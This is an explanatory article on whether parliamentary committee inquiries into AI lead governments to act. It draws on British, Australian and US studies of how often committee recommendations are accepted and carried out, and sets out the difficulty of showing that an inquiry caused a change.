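# Do legislative inquiries into AI change government action?

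## What a legislative inquiry is and how its effect is measured

A legislative inquiry is an investigation in which a committee of a legislature takes evidence and usually publishes a report. In the report, the committee normally makes recommendations, which are requests for action, unlike conclusions, which only state a view. Legislatures have long used inquiries to examine what governments do, and since the late 2010s many have held inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI). The recommendations range from better public guidance to new laws and regulators. Many concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some British recommendations also concern the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

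Governments carry out a fair share of what legislative committees recommend, and they adopt small changes more readily than large ones. It is much harder to show that a government would not have acted without the inquiry, and researchers have done so for only a few decisions. The record on AI is also short, and changes of government and incidents involving AI systems have put pressure on policy at the same time as the committees.

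### How an inquiry runs

In the British Parliament, for example, select committees are small groups of members that each examine a department or a theme. Under the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence*, a committee chooses its own subjects within the terms of reference that the House has set for it. It then invites written submissions, questions panels of witnesses in person, and writes a report with recommendations for the government. The House of Commons described this as the usual pattern in guidance of June 2022, and set no fixed length for an inquiry.

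*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is the result of a full-length inquiry of this kind. The committee, whose members come from both Houses, began in July 2025 by asking whether existing law protected human rights well enough against AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, including academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the Minister for AI. It reported on 14 September 2026 and called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. By then the government had known the committee's question for fourteen months.

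Select committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but they cannot punish contempt themselves. *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), the Cabinet Office guidance that civil servants call the Osmotherly Rules, leaves that to the House as a whole. Ministers decide which official will represent them, and the official speaks on the minister's behalf and under the minister's direction. A committee that insists on a particular person can order that person to attend and ask the House to enforce the order. The Cabinet Office calls this a very exceptional step, and even then the official remains under ministerial instruction.

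People outside government can sometimes ignore a summons from a committee. Civil Service World, in *Select committees*, recalled the public's dismay when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, failed to appear before a Commons committee that had summoned him over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The House of Commons Liaison Committee, in *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019), considered leaving the power to summon witnesses as it was, reasserting the House's claim to punish those who defy it, or putting the power into statute. Its members, who chair the other committees, did not agree on one option.

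Committees of the US Congress have firmer legal authority to demand evidence. Anyone who receives a valid congressional subpoena, a formal order to testify or hand over documents, must legally comply unless a privilege or another legal justification excuses them. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, has testified that a subpoena is only as effective as the means of enforcing it.

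A committee cannot use these powers to enforce its recommendations. It can press a minister to explain a policy, but it cannot make the government adopt a different one. British select committees formally report to the House rather than to the government, although most of their recommendations are for ministers.

### The duty to reply

In some countries, a committee can expect a government response, which is the government's formal written reply to the committee's report. In Britain, the government must provide one. The Cabinet Office tells departments to aim to respond within two months of publication, for both Commons and Lords reports. A department that needs longer should write to the committee with its reasons and a likely date, and should take more than six months only in exceptional circumstances. The latest version of this guidance on the UK government's *Departmental evidence and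 response to select committees* (2010) page is from October 2014.

The government itself undertook to reply to committee reports within two months, and the penalty for missing that limit is publicity. In 2018 the House of Lords Procedure Committee, in *Private notice questions timing; Noting overdue Government responses to select committee reports*, arranged for the daily Lords business paper to list overdue replies. A year later, the Liaison Committee said it would refer persistently late departments to the Leader of the House of Commons, who is a government minister. The government has still missed the limit. In a written answer of 9 March 2026, available on Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) page, the Leader of the Lords counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that the government had not answered in time. The count excludes three committees whose reports usually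 feed into bills, including the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

Australian governments must answer reports to the Senate within three months. The Australian Senate's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports* traces this practice to a resolution of 14 March 1973. Governments have six months to answer reports to the House of Representatives (Gill 2023, for the Australian Parliamentary Library). The House set that limit by resolution in 2010, and the Australian Senate (2020) noted in its list of late replies that its own three-month limit still applied. James (2009), in *Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Inquiries*, gives three months for House reports too, because it predates the 2010 resolution and governments from 1983 onwards had promised to reply within that time.

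Five years after the 1973 resolution, ministers had tabled only one reply in accordance with it, according to the Australian Senate's history. Since 1979 the President of the Senate, its presiding officer, has reported regularly on missing replies, and the lists are still long. Gill found that replies to most of the 2022 reports that called for one were already overdue, and that the oldest report without a final response dated from 2002. Gill also found no apparent consequence for a government that never replies. In 2026 David Pocock's *Government squanders Parliament's best work as committee reports pile up* put the backlog at 50 House and joint reports, with more than half of the replies over a year late, and more than 80 Senate reports with overdue replies. Pocock, an independent senator, was campaigning for better tracking, but his figures fit the pattern in the President's lists. The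 government was also late in answering a report on AI.

The United States has no general rule that the executive must answer a committee's report, although Congress can write reporting duties into particular laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) covers hearings, subpoenas, audits and limits on spending. The nearest equivalent to the British and Australian duty applies to recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation must tell Congress in writing, within 180 days of the report, what action the agency has taken or plans to take. GAO cannot compel the agency to act, and the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) counts over 5,000 GAO recommendations still open.

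Researchers studying Britain or Australia can therefore read the government's answer to each recommendation, once it arrives. For Congress, they usually have to rely on bills, budgets and what agencies later do.

### From recommendation to effect

Acceptance means how favourably the government replies to a recommendation. Implementation means whether the government took the recommended action, in full or in part. A minister can accept a recommendation and never act on it, or reject it in the reply and adopt it two years later under another name. Uptake covers both acceptance and implementation where the difference does not matter. Taking the recommended action may or may not reduce the problem that worried the committee.

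Acceptance is the easiest to record, though replies are rarely a plain yes or no. Gill lists the wording Australian governments use to respond to each recommendation, from "supports" and "agrees in principle" to "notes" and outright refusal. Researchers who classify "agrees in principle" differently will get different success rates from the same replies.

Implementation takes more work to measure, because someone has to find out what happened after the government replied. Often the only record is self-reported implementation, meaning the responsible department says it has carried out a recommendation and nobody outside checks. The annual progress reports that the Liaison Committee requested from every British department in 2019 would have been self-reported. A committee can also hold a follow-up inquiry into what became of an earlier report's recommendations, and question ministers on the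 gaps.

Malcolm Aldons, a former secretary of Australian parliamentary committees, turned the exercise into a scoring method, which James describes. The researcher first discards "soft" recommendations, those asking the government to "continue to" do something, because they cannot influence it. The researcher then classifies each remaining recommendation as policy or administration, and each reply as agreement, partial agreement or disagreement, and checks whether the government has committed to act on the recommendations it accepted. A report is effective if the government accepts at least half of its recommendations and commits to acting on at least half of those. For a report with twenty recommendations, that means accepting ten and committing to act on five. A report is also effective, whatever the totals, if the government implements a key recommendation. Aldons gave most weight to the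 commitment because "acceptance does not necessarily mean that the government is going to do something new".

The upper house of the New South Wales parliament tried the method on two of its own committee's reports in 2001. This exposed badly drafted recommendations and showed where the committee needed to follow up. But the house objected that the score measured only the government's reaction and ignored everything else an inquiry does. James similarly argues that an inquiry lets citizens put their views on record and brings facts into the open, sometimes without making any recommendation. Both points are fair, but they concern whether inquiries are worth holding. They are relevant to government action only where the publicity later leads a minister to act.

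Most studies look only at whether governments accept or implement a committee's recommendations. Brennan, in *Analysing Government Responses to Committee Reports*, judged the influence of Australian House committees from the government's replies. A British study of seven House of Commons committees traced recommendations through to implementation. Hardly any studies examine whether the problem shrank. For the human rights committee's proposals, that would mean measuring how often AI systems discriminate against people before and after a new regulator starts work, and ruling out other causes of any change.

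### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete record of implementation does not show the counterfactual, meaning what the government would have done without the inquiry. Suppose a ministry spends the winter drafting a rule that requires AI companies to report serious accidents within three days, and tells nobody outside government. In the spring a parliamentary committee opens an inquiry into AI accidents, and in the autumn it recommends the same rule. The ministry brings the rule into force the following year, on the date it had already planned, so the recommendation has been implemented even though the inquiry changed nothing.

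Suppose the ministry accepts the recommendation. A count of acceptances would then include a false success for the committee, and the ministry would have no reason to correct the record, since agreeing requires nothing new of it. Aldons's method would not catch the mistake. It filters out requests to "continue to" do something, but this committee did not know about the draft and asked the government to introduce a rule. If the accident rule was the key recommendation, the method would rate the whole report as effective even if ministers rejected every other recommendation.

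The ministry might instead send an "already doing" reply, saying that it was taking the recommended action anyway, which is true in this case. A researcher who counts the reply as acceptance gives the committee credit it has not earned, and one who counts it as rejection makes the committee look ignored when the ministry agreed with it. Setting such replies aside avoids both errors here. But a ministry could send the identical reply if it had shelved its draft for two years and revived it only after hearing of the inquiry, and setting that reply aside would hide the inquiry's real influence.

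Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for cases where officials change a decision because a committee might examine it. James observes that departments often pick up issues while an inquiry is under way. A change the inquiry prompted may therefore already be government policy by the time the report appears.

In the invented case, later action is the most misleading of the three kinds of evidence, although it looks like the strongest. A researcher who checks the law a year later will find a rule that matches the recommendation and came into force after the report, and will record full implementation.

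Researchers can guard against some of this by coding how far a recommendation departs from existing policy, as none or small, medium, or large. When a government adopts a small change, the most likely explanation is often that the work was already under way, so large changes are better evidence of influence. This works only to the extent that existing policy is public. Researchers would code the accident rule as a large change, even though a secret draft had already made its adoption certain.

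The direct way to tell whether an inquiry changed government action is to find out what the ministry was planning before the inquiry began. Committees are badly placed to do that, because the Cabinet Office instructs officials who give evidence to avoid, as far as possible, discussing the merits of alternative policies, including their own advice to ministers. Other events can also explain a change in policy. As the Joint Committee on Human Rights finished its AI inquiry in the summer of 2026, a new Prime Minister took office and gave the Minister for AI a seat at Cabinet meetings. If the AI bill that the committee wanted does appear, the new administration's own priorities will be as plausible a cause as the report.

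Researchers and parliaments have studied the effect of inquiries by tracing every recommendation in a set of reports, keeping official trackers, and revisiting old reports, as the House of Lords did with its 2018 report on AI. Other evidence on AI includes the British government's recent replies and a before-and-after comparison in Australia. Statistical studies of the US Congress and reconstructions of single decisions in the Netherlands and the European Union come closest to showing whether inquiries cause changes in government action.

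## How often committee recommendations are carried out

The fullest count of what happens to committee recommendations covers the House of Commons under the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. In *Selective Influence*, Meg Russell and Meghan Benton (2011) tracked how the government replied to the recommendations of seven select committees and what it then did. They found that the government accepted about two in five at least in part, and carried out a similar share. Researchers in Britain and Australia have since reused their coding scheme or compared their own results with theirs, so most of the other counts make sense only when compared with this one.

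### How Russell and Benton counted

The Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, worked on the project with the House of Commons staff who serve select committees. According to Brennan, the sample was 216 reports. Russell and Benton kept only the recommendations clearly aimed at central government, because only the government had a duty to reply, and coded what happened to 1,831 of them. They also coded press coverage of the committees and interviewed 56 people, including committee chairs, members and staff, and civil servants.

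The researchers rated each reply on a five-point scale: accepted, partly accepted, neither accepted nor rejected, partly rejected, or rejected. They used a scale because British departments often reply without a clear yes or no. Suppose a committee asks a department to publish a list of the automated systems it uses to decide benefit claims and to update the list every year. A department that agrees to publish the list once has partly accepted the recommendation. One that promises to consider the idea has neither accepted nor rejected it. One that says its annual report already covers the main systems and offers to add a page has probably partly rejected it. The scale also allowed for implicit answers, such as a reply that describes doing what the committee wanted without using the word "accept".

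On this scale the government fully or partly accepted 728 of the 1,831 recommendations, or 40%. It fully accepted only 12%. In Brennan's summary of the results, the government partly or implicitly accepted another 28%, neither accepted nor rejected 25%, partly or implicitly rejected 28%, and fully rejected 5% (the rounded shares add up to 98%). So only about one recommendation in six got a clear yes or no. The classification of the rest depends on how a coder read the reply, and a slightly harsher reading of the partial acceptances would lower the 40% substantially.

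### From the reply to the action

Russell and Benton then looked for evidence of what the government had done. They excluded recommendations that nobody could measure, such as a request that a minister take a problem more seriously, and those the government said it was "already doing". Of the remaining 1,334 recommendations, the government had fully or partly implemented 592, or 44%.

The share of measurable recommendations that the government demonstrably did not implement was 15%, rather than the 19% given in the text of *Selective Influence*. In the table that breaks the results down by committee, the rows add up to 259 recommendations with no evidence of implementation and 201 with evidence of non-implementation, but the totals printed under those two columns are swapped. The 19% is the share with no evidence of implementation. Some of those 259 may have had an effect that left no public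 trace, since a department can change its internal practice without telling anyone. Russell and Benton counted another 282, about a fifth of the measurable total, neither as at least partly implemented nor as left undone.

The government's reply to a recommendation was a good guide to whether it was later carried out. The government fully or partly implemented 84% of the recommendations it had accepted, 58% of those it had partly accepted, 21% of those it had partly rejected and 6% of those it had rejected. A researcher who has only the replies can therefore make a reasonable guess at implementation if the replies are clear, though the guess will still be wrong in many cases.

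Brennan describes an Australian case of each kind of mismatch. In November 2015 a House of Representatives committee found that the Treasury had stopped carrying out a recommendation it had formally agreed to. The Treasury had not told the audit office or the parliamentary accounts committee, whose earlier reports had led to the inquiry, and the change came to light only because a later committee checked. In the other case, a committee on the development of northern Australia reported in September 2014, and by June 2015 the government had announced money for several of the measures the committee wanted. The government did not formally reply until October 2017, so anyone counting replies before then would have recorded the report as ignored.

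### What the exclusions do to the rate

The 44% implementation rate and the 40% acceptance rate are calculated from different totals, so they do not show that the government did more than it promised. The government accepted 728 of 1,831 recommendations (40%) and implemented 592, which is 32% of the same total.

Russell and Benton had good reasons for leaving 497 recommendations out of the 44% figure. Had they included them, the share carried out would be between 32%, if the government did nothing in the excluded group, and 59%, if it did everything. The true share is probably some way above 32%, since a department that says it is already doing something is often doing it.

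Counting truthful "already doing" replies as successes would give a rate above 32%. That higher rate is the better measure of how often the things committees ask for happen. The 32% figure is more useful for judging whether inquiries change government action, though even it includes measures the government might have taken anyway.

Russell and Benton were encouraged more by the number of recommendations accepted than by the acceptance rate. *The impact of house of commons select committees*, a summary by the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the project, gives their estimates for the whole system. Between 1997 and 2010, select committees probably produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports containing about 19,000 recommendations to central government, or about 1,450 a year. If the government accepted 40% of those, it accepted nearly 600 a year. According to Brennan, Russell and Benton estimated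 that more than 200 of the recommendations accepted each year asked for a medium or large change, and judged committees "considerably influential" on that basis.

The extrapolation assumes that the seven committees resembled the others, but committees differ widely. For example, the government accepts close to 90% of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's recommendations. A large total also partly reflects how many recommendations committees write. A committee that splits one demand into five recommendations, all accepted, has no more effect than a committee that makes the demand once.

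The count leaves out influence that doesn't come through recommendations. The project's interviews pointed to seven other kinds, including drawing evidence together, moving a subject up a minister's list of priorities, and what the Nuffield Foundation's summary calls "generating fear", which is close to anticipated reactions. If such effects are common, the 32% figure understates committees' influence, but nobody has quantified them.

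### Earlier and narrower British counts

Other researchers have reported rates for British committees ranging from 5% to 60%, mostly because they used different definitions and studied different committees. The highest rate comes from Hawes's 1993 study of committees and environmental policy, which combined government replies with case studies and interviews and found that the government accepted 60% of recommendations. Hawes also concluded that influence could take a long time and was not always visible. In 1992, Hawes had noted that governments sometimes reject a recommendation and implement it later.

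The lowest acceptance rate comes from *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, by Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon, which covers the House of Commons Education and Skills Committee from 1997 to 2005. They judged that the government had accepted 5% of the committee's recommendations, using a stricter definition of acceptance than Russell and Benton's. That figure is therefore best compared with the 12% that Russell and Benton coded as fully accepted, and the gap is small enough that a difference in committees or coders could explain it. Hindmoor and colleagues also checked whether recommendations later appeared in legislation, but they did not follow up action that needed no law. Much of what committees request, such as guidance, research or the release of information, can be done without legislation. In interviews, politicians and civil servants gave examples of the committee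 influencing policy, but Hindmoor and colleagues had difficulty finding a pattern.

Caygill (2018), in *A Tale of Two Houses*, studied a narrower activity, post-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines whether an Act already in force is working as Parliament intended. Caygill's companion paper, *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, covers all 20 full inquiries of this kind in both Houses between 2005 and 2017, and matches every recommendation to central government with the reply it received. It measures acceptance on Russell and Benton's five-point scale, slightly reworded. It uses a finer scale for the size of change, because Russell and Benton's "medium" category grouped requests for more money with requests to amend an Act. Caygill split that category into three and separated recommendations for no change from those for a small change.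 Two people coded every report, and coders from outside the research team checked a sample.

Caygill concluded that the committees had mostly made weaker recommendations, and that governments were more likely to reject a recommendation the stronger the action it called for. A committee can therefore raise its overall rate by asking for less, and Russell and Benton, like Aldons in Australia, thought that some committees might do so on purpose. A rate of 60% for a committee that mostly asks for clearer guidance could represent less influence than a rate of 20% for one that asks for new laws.

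The results also depend on what counts as a single recommendation. Both papers cover 20 reports and 20 replies, but the seminar paper has 468 recommendations and the other has 504. This is probably because in the second paper Caygill split recommendations that called for more than one action, so that each action could have its own result. If a government agrees to two of the three actions in a recommendation, that is one partial acceptance under the first method, but two acceptances and one rejection under the second.

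The choice of subject affects how often a committee's recommendations are carried out. The House of Lords sets up temporary committees to review particular Acts, and a clerk told Caygill that the House tries "to avoid anything too politically controversial" when choosing the Acts. Of the 20 Acts these committees reviewed, 17 came from the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010, and many of the reviews took place after Labour had lost office. A minister may find it easier to accept criticism of a predecessor's law than of the government's own. AI committees rarely have that advantage, because they mostly ask ministers to act on current policy.

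### Australia and New Zealand

Australian researchers usually count only the government's replies to recommendations, and their main difficulty is that many recommendations never get one. Monk, whose work Brennan summarises, studied 100 reports by House, Senate and joint committees from the parliament of 2001 to 2004, a third of them on bills. The government had replied to 68. The average report had 11 recommendations backed by a majority of the committee, and the government accepted three of them, or 27%. It accepted almost none of those that only a minority of members supported.

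Brennan compared committee reports from two lower houses. The comparison covered 22 policy reports, with 258 recommendations, from standing committees of the federal House of Representatives in the parliament of 2013 to 2016. It also covered 16 reports, with 212 recommendations, from the equivalent committees of the New South Wales Legislative Assembly from 2011 to 2015. Brennan excluded inquiries into bills. Brennan also excluded select committees, which a house sets up for a single issue, because their recommendations seemed more likely to succeed and would have raised the rates.

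The New South Wales government had answered every report within 224 days. By the start of 2018 the federal government had not answered nine of the 22 reports, and those nine contained 131 of the 258 recommendations (51%). Its replies to the others took 676 days on average. The federal reports were more recent, so the government had had less time to deal with them, but every one was already well past the six-month limit.

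Australian replies use set phrases, so the coding needs less judgement than in Britain. The rate still moves a long way with two decisions: whether "agreed in principle" is a success, and whether unanswered recommendations stay in the base. Brennan's counts give these results:

| What counts as acceptance | Base | House of Representatives | New South Wales Legislative Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
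| Agreed in full | Answered recommendations | 27% | 45% |
| Agreed in full or in part | Answered recommendations | 31% | 53% |
| Agreed in full, in part or in principle | Answered recommendations | 48% | 74% |
| Agreed in full or in part | All recommendations | 15% | 53% |
| Agreed in full, in part or in principle | All recommendations | 23% | 74% |

Depending on the measure used, the government agreed with nearly half of House committee recommendations or with 15%. Russell and Benton's 40% included implicit and partial acceptance, so the closest Australian equivalent is probably the 48%, or the 31% if agreement "in principle" is regarded as an evasion. Brennan noted that the 27% matches Monk's figure exactly, but the match is weaker support than it seems because Monk's sample included the Senate and inquiries into bills, which Brennan's did not.

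Brennan could not establish why New South Wales committees did so much better. They may have asked for modest, uncontroversial things, or the state government may have taken them more seriously, and counting replies cannot show which. Vaguer answers do not explain the state government's speed, because it agreed in principle to or merely "noted" 39% of recommendations, compared with 58% of those the federal government answered.

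In June 2013 the federal House committee on social policy and legal affairs made 11 recommendations about crimes at sea, following a coroner's inquest into a death on a cruise ship. Sixteen months later the government agreed to two, agreed in principle to four, noted two and rejected three. The committee then took the unusual step of opening an inquiry into the government's reply. It complained that it could not tell from "noted" or "agreed in principle" whether anything further would happen, repeated most of the recommendations the government had not accepted, and asked for an answer by the end of 2015. The government replied in September 2016 and did not change its position. It agreed in principle to a recommendation about a voluntary agreement with cruise operators on passenger information, but did not commit to the progress report the committee had requested.

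In New Zealand, government replies can be too vague to calculate an acceptance rate. Hill, as summarised by Brennan, examined 43 committee reports from 1999 to 2005. In 20 cases the government commented on the recommendations without accepting or rejecting them. Only eight reports received a reply that explicitly accepted or rejected each recommendation. The government accepted everything in two of those eight and gave mixed answers in the other six, but eight reports with unusually clear replies are a poor basis for estimating acceptance in the rest.

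### When a high rate means little

The highest Australian figures come from Queensland. Rutherford (2025), in *Committee effectiveness in the pursuit of executive accountability*, reports that in 2023–24 the Queensland government, in its replies to committee reports on bills, accepted 17 of 19 proposed amendments to legislation and 51 of 53 other recommendations. The combined rate of 94% is more than twice the British rate and more than three times the federal Australian one.

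Few people would call Queensland's committees the most influential in the English-speaking world. The state parliament has a single chamber, and members of the governing party chair the committees for each policy area and normally hold a casting vote. Almost all of the committees' inquiries that year, 65 of 72, were into bills, and the government can have a bill declared urgent to shorten its examination. Rutherford cites two earlier Queensland studies. Honeyman applied Aldons's scoring method to the years 1996 to 2010 and found that committee recommendations usually supported the government's line. Dewar studied two later inquiries, in which the recommendations followed party positions rather than what most submissions had said.

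A government with a majority on the committee can settle its disagreements before the report appears, so the report contains little for it to reject. A figure of 94% may therefore measure how far the committee already agreed with ministers. It could also include cases of real influence, where government members privately persuaded a minister to accept a change and the committee then recommended it, but the totals do not separate these cases from prior agreement.

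Rutherford concludes that researchers should study outcomes less and process more, such as how widely a committee consults and whether it can choose its own subjects. That year the Queensland committees considered 4,745 submissions and called 1,428 witnesses, work that is left out of a count of accepted recommendations. Like the New South Wales objection to Aldons's method, this argument is about the value of a parliament's work, not whether governments do what committees ask. A committee can consult thousands of people without changing the minister's mind, for example if it only repeats the minister's view.

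British select committees are less exposed to this problem. They choose their own subjects and try to write reports that members of all parties can support. Since 2010 the House has elected their chairs, which took the power to hand out those posts away from party managers. Their rates are lower than Queensland's, partly because they are freer to ask for things the government does not want.

### The figures as a base rate for AI

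Almost all of these figures predate parliamentary inquiries into AI. Russell and Benton's reports end in 2010, Brennan's in 2016 and Caygill's in 2017, and the Queensland results are later but not specific to AI. The figures can serve as a base rate for what to expect from an ordinary committee report before considering its subject. On the British figures, a government that receives a report with 50 recommendations would accept about 20 at least in part, including about six in full. Over the following years, it would visibly carry out between 16 and 22 in full or in part.

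AI reports could fall short of that 44% for reasons unrelated to ministers' attitude to AI. By the time Russell and Benton published in 2011, the government had had more than a decade to act on the oldest reports in their sample, while many AI reports are only a year or two old. An early count of implementation will fall below 44% even if the recommendations are eventually carried out at the same rate. For a recent report, acceptance is a fairer comparison once the government has replied. Many AI committees also ask for new laws and regulators, and governments grant large requests less often than small ones.

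The British base rate of 40% comes from a period before the 2010 reforms, when one party was in office throughout. Caygill cites researchers who think committees have become more independent and more powerful since then, which would make 40% too low for a committee reporting today. Nobody has repeated the full study, covering both government replies and later action, for a more recent parliament.

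## Which recommendations succeed

Between 1997 and 2010, the British government was about three times as likely to make the small changes that committees asked for as the large ones. Russell and Benton found that it at least partly implemented 61% of the small changes in their sample, 35% of the medium ones and 21% of the large ones. These figures have the same exclusions as their overall implementation rate of 44%.

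Small changes are easy to grant. An official can often reword a form or add a table to an annual report without involving a minister. A large change usually needs money, the agreement of other departments, and a minister willing to concede that the existing policy was wrong. Part of the gap between 61% and 21% probably also comes from small changes that were already under way, since departments won't always have said so in their replies.

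The type of action requested mattered too. The government implemented 61% of requests to disclose information and 51% of requests for guidance, but only 38% of requests for legislation and the same share of requests for funding. A department can usually publish figures or rewrite its guidance alone, but a new law needs time in Parliament and new money normally needs the Treasury's approval, so a department may agree with a committee and still be unable to do what it asks. The 38% for legislation is well above the 21% for large changes, which suggests that many requests for legislation were for modest amendments rather than new Acts.

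Russell and Benton also tested four characteristics that a committee's critics and admirers often mention:

- **The chair's party.** Ministers might be less willing to help a chair from the opposition. They might also find it harder to dismiss a report that their own party's members had signed under an opposition chair.
- **The stage of policy.** A committee can raise a subject before the government has a policy on it, which political scientists call agenda-setting. It can also comment on a government proposal or review a policy already in force.
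- **Newspaper coverage.** A report that makes the news may be harder to ignore.
- **Whether it was a main recommendation.** A government could grant a dozen side requests and refuse the one the committee cared about most.

### What the regressions show

These characteristics overlap. For example, a request to publish figures is usually also a request for a small change. Russell and Benton used regressions to separate their effects. A regression estimates how much an outcome varies with one characteristic while the others in the analysis stay the same. If committees mostly asked for guidance when they wanted something small, guidance would have a high success rate even if the type of action made no difference. A regression in effect compares requests for guidance with other requests of the same size, and attributes only the remaining difference in success rates to guidance.

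The size of the change a recommendation called for was the most consistent predictor of whether it succeeded. Requests for disclosure and guidance also did better than others, even after allowing for their size. Newspaper coverage and agenda-setting had no clear effect, but they may still matter in some cases. Headlines might push one minister to act and make another reluctant to be seen backing down, and these effects would cancel out in an average.

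Committees with opposition chairs did better at getting their recommendations implemented. But the sample included only two such chairs, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of their party from that of their personalities, their subjects or the ministers they dealt with. This is weak evidence that an opposition chair running an AI inquiry today would have the same advantage.

Characteristics of the recommendations, such as size and type of action, account for only 14.3% and 12.7% of the variance in outcomes in the two basic regression models. The remaining 85% or so must come from things the models omit, such as a minister's own views, the state of the budget and luck, and from inconsistency in the coding.

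A further model adds the government's reply as a predictor and explains 35.7%. The improvement is expected because the reply was a good guide to what the government later did. The model helps researchers forecast implementation once the reply has arrived, but it is less useful to a committee still drafting its recommendations, because the committee doesn't choose the reply.

### The expected result for one report

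The success rates by size of change are still useful for predicting how many of a report's recommendations the government will carry out. If a report has 12 recommendations that ask for a small change, 16 for a medium one and 2 for a large one, multiplying each number by its success rate and adding the results gives the expected total.

| Size of change | Recommendations | Share implemented | Expected number implemented |
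|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 61% | 7.3 |
| Medium | 16 | 35% | 5.6 |
| Large | 2 | 21% | 0.4 |
| All | 30 | 44% | 13.3 |

The committee should expect the government to implement about 13 of the 30 recommendations, at least in part, and more than half of those 13 to be small changes. That is the total if all 30 can be checked and none gets an "already doing" reply, so a real report of this length would probably fall somewhat short of it.

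The number for any one report could be quite different. If the government decided each recommendation separately, chance alone would put the number between about 8 and 18 in most reports of this kind. In practice the range is wider because governments tend to accept or reject recommendations together, since a minister who rejects a committee's account of the problem will reject most of its proposed solutions.

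The outcomes of the two large requests are the hardest to predict. At these rates, there is a little over a one-in-three chance that the government implements at least one of them, and about a 4% chance that it implements both. So the committee could easily get 13 recommendations implemented but neither of the two that would have changed the most.

Now suppose a second, more ambitious committee reverses the proportions, making 2 small requests, 16 medium and 12 large. The expected total falls to about 9, or 31%. The second committee would look less influential by overall rate, but it should expect two or three large changes, while the first will probably get none. This assumes that the 21% rate would hold for a committee that made many large requests at once. The rate might well drop, because ministers have limited time and money for large changes.

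### Requests for new laws and powers over AI

Reports on AI often resemble the second committee's. For instance, the AI bill, the regulator and the ban that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would each count as a large change. The best starting estimate for each is therefore the 21% figure for large changes. The 38% figure for legislation is too high because that category includes minor amendments.

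The three requests' chances of success are also closely linked. A ban and a regulator with powers to enforce it would both need a law, and a single bill could deliver all three requests. If the government introduces that bill, the committee may get nearly everything. If it doesn't, the committee will probably get none of its main demands. The government could still carry out a respectable share of the smaller recommendations, and the report's overall implementation rate would then look ordinary.

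A committee that wants better testing of frontier AI could make three requests with very different odds of success. It could ask the government to publish a list of the companies that let AISI test their models before release. Requests for disclosure and requests for small changes each succeed about 61% of the time, and this request is both. The committee could also ask for guidance telling departments to prefer tested models when they buy AI services, or for a law requiring companies to give AISI access. The law has by far the lowest chance of success, but only it would bind a company that refuses to cooperate. The published list might embarrass a few companies into cooperating, but they could also ignore it.

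A low success rate for an AI inquiry may reflect how demanding its recommendations were. If a government implements 9 of 30 demanding recommendations, that 30% is well below the 44% average but in line with Russell and Benton's rates for such a report. A researcher would need to compare equally demanding recommendations before concluding that ministers are especially unwilling to accept advice on AI.

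### Evidence, persistence and overlooked subjects

Russell and Benton's interviews covered factors that are hard to code. The interviewees thought committees were more successful when they presented new evidence, followed up on their reports, chose subjects the government had overlooked and agreed across party lines.

New evidence gives ministers a reason to change course other than an opponent's opinion. Recommendations on overlooked subjects have a different advantage, because ministers have no settled position to defend and officials working on the subject may welcome the attention. But the regressions showed no clear effect for agenda-setting. The interviewees may have remembered the successes and forgotten the subjects that stayed neglected. The effect may also exist but come too slowly, or under too many other names, to show up in a count of recommendations.

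AI as a whole now gets attention in Britain, so a committee that wants the advantage of an overlooked subject would have to look for narrower questions, such as how one department checks the AI systems it buys.

The main evidence for the parliament of 2010 to 2015 is *Select committees under scrutiny*, a study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. It draws on more than forty interviews, along with roundtables and informal meetings, and concentrates on the Defence Committee, the Home Affairs Committee and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a temporary committee of both Houses. The researchers asked people on both sides of the inquiries what had made a difference to government, rather than counting recommendations.

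They identified six sources of influence, which CfGS, a British charity that supports scrutiny in local government, lists as status, formal powers, relationships, expertise, respect and communications. The Institute advised committees to work harder on the "softer" sources, such as expertise and relationships, and to be slower to fall back on their formal status and powers. Respect for a committee's knowledge gives a minister a reason to adopt its ideas, which a summons does not.

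The Institute also stressed "pester power". Officials have a reason to keep working on a subject if they know roughly when a committee will return to it. This supports what Russell and Benton's interviewees thought about follow-up, although neither study measured its effect. Follow-up also takes time from new inquiries. In 2019 the House of Commons Liaison Committee proposed that each committee publish a strategy at the start of a parliament, partly to balance the amount of activity against the depth of inquiries and the time for follow-up.

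Hannah White, who carried out the Institute's research, found that hearings could matter as much as reports. In *Select committees under scrutiny*, a comment article published with the study, she says that many more interviewees mentioned the Home Affairs Committee's evidence sessions than the resulting reports. If that is typical, some of an AI inquiry's influence will come from sessions where ministers or company executives have to explain themselves in public, weeks or months before the inquiry makes any recommendations. But interviewees may simply remember a televised confrontation better than a document.

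According to White, committees are tempted to use their questioning to get quick results, such as an apology, a resignation or a reversal of policy, because they can easily claim the credit. These results may do little for the long-term outcome the committee wants, and this style of questioning can also sour relations. White describes relations between the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee in that parliament as particularly unproductive. An AI committee that relies on a department or a company for technical information has more to lose from a bad relationship than one whose evidence is already public.

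All of these findings rest on the opinions of people who took part. The Institute pointed out that departments gain little by crediting a committee with an improvement. Committee members have the opposite incentive. Committees could have collected better evidence themselves, but White found them "remarkably incurious about their own impact", and they seldom asked for feedback from the people they examined. The Institute recommended routine impact evaluations of inquiries, which PSA Parliaments' *New report from the Institute for Government on select committees* (2015) describes as including feedback from witnesses and a check on the demand for reports.

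### Cross-party agreement

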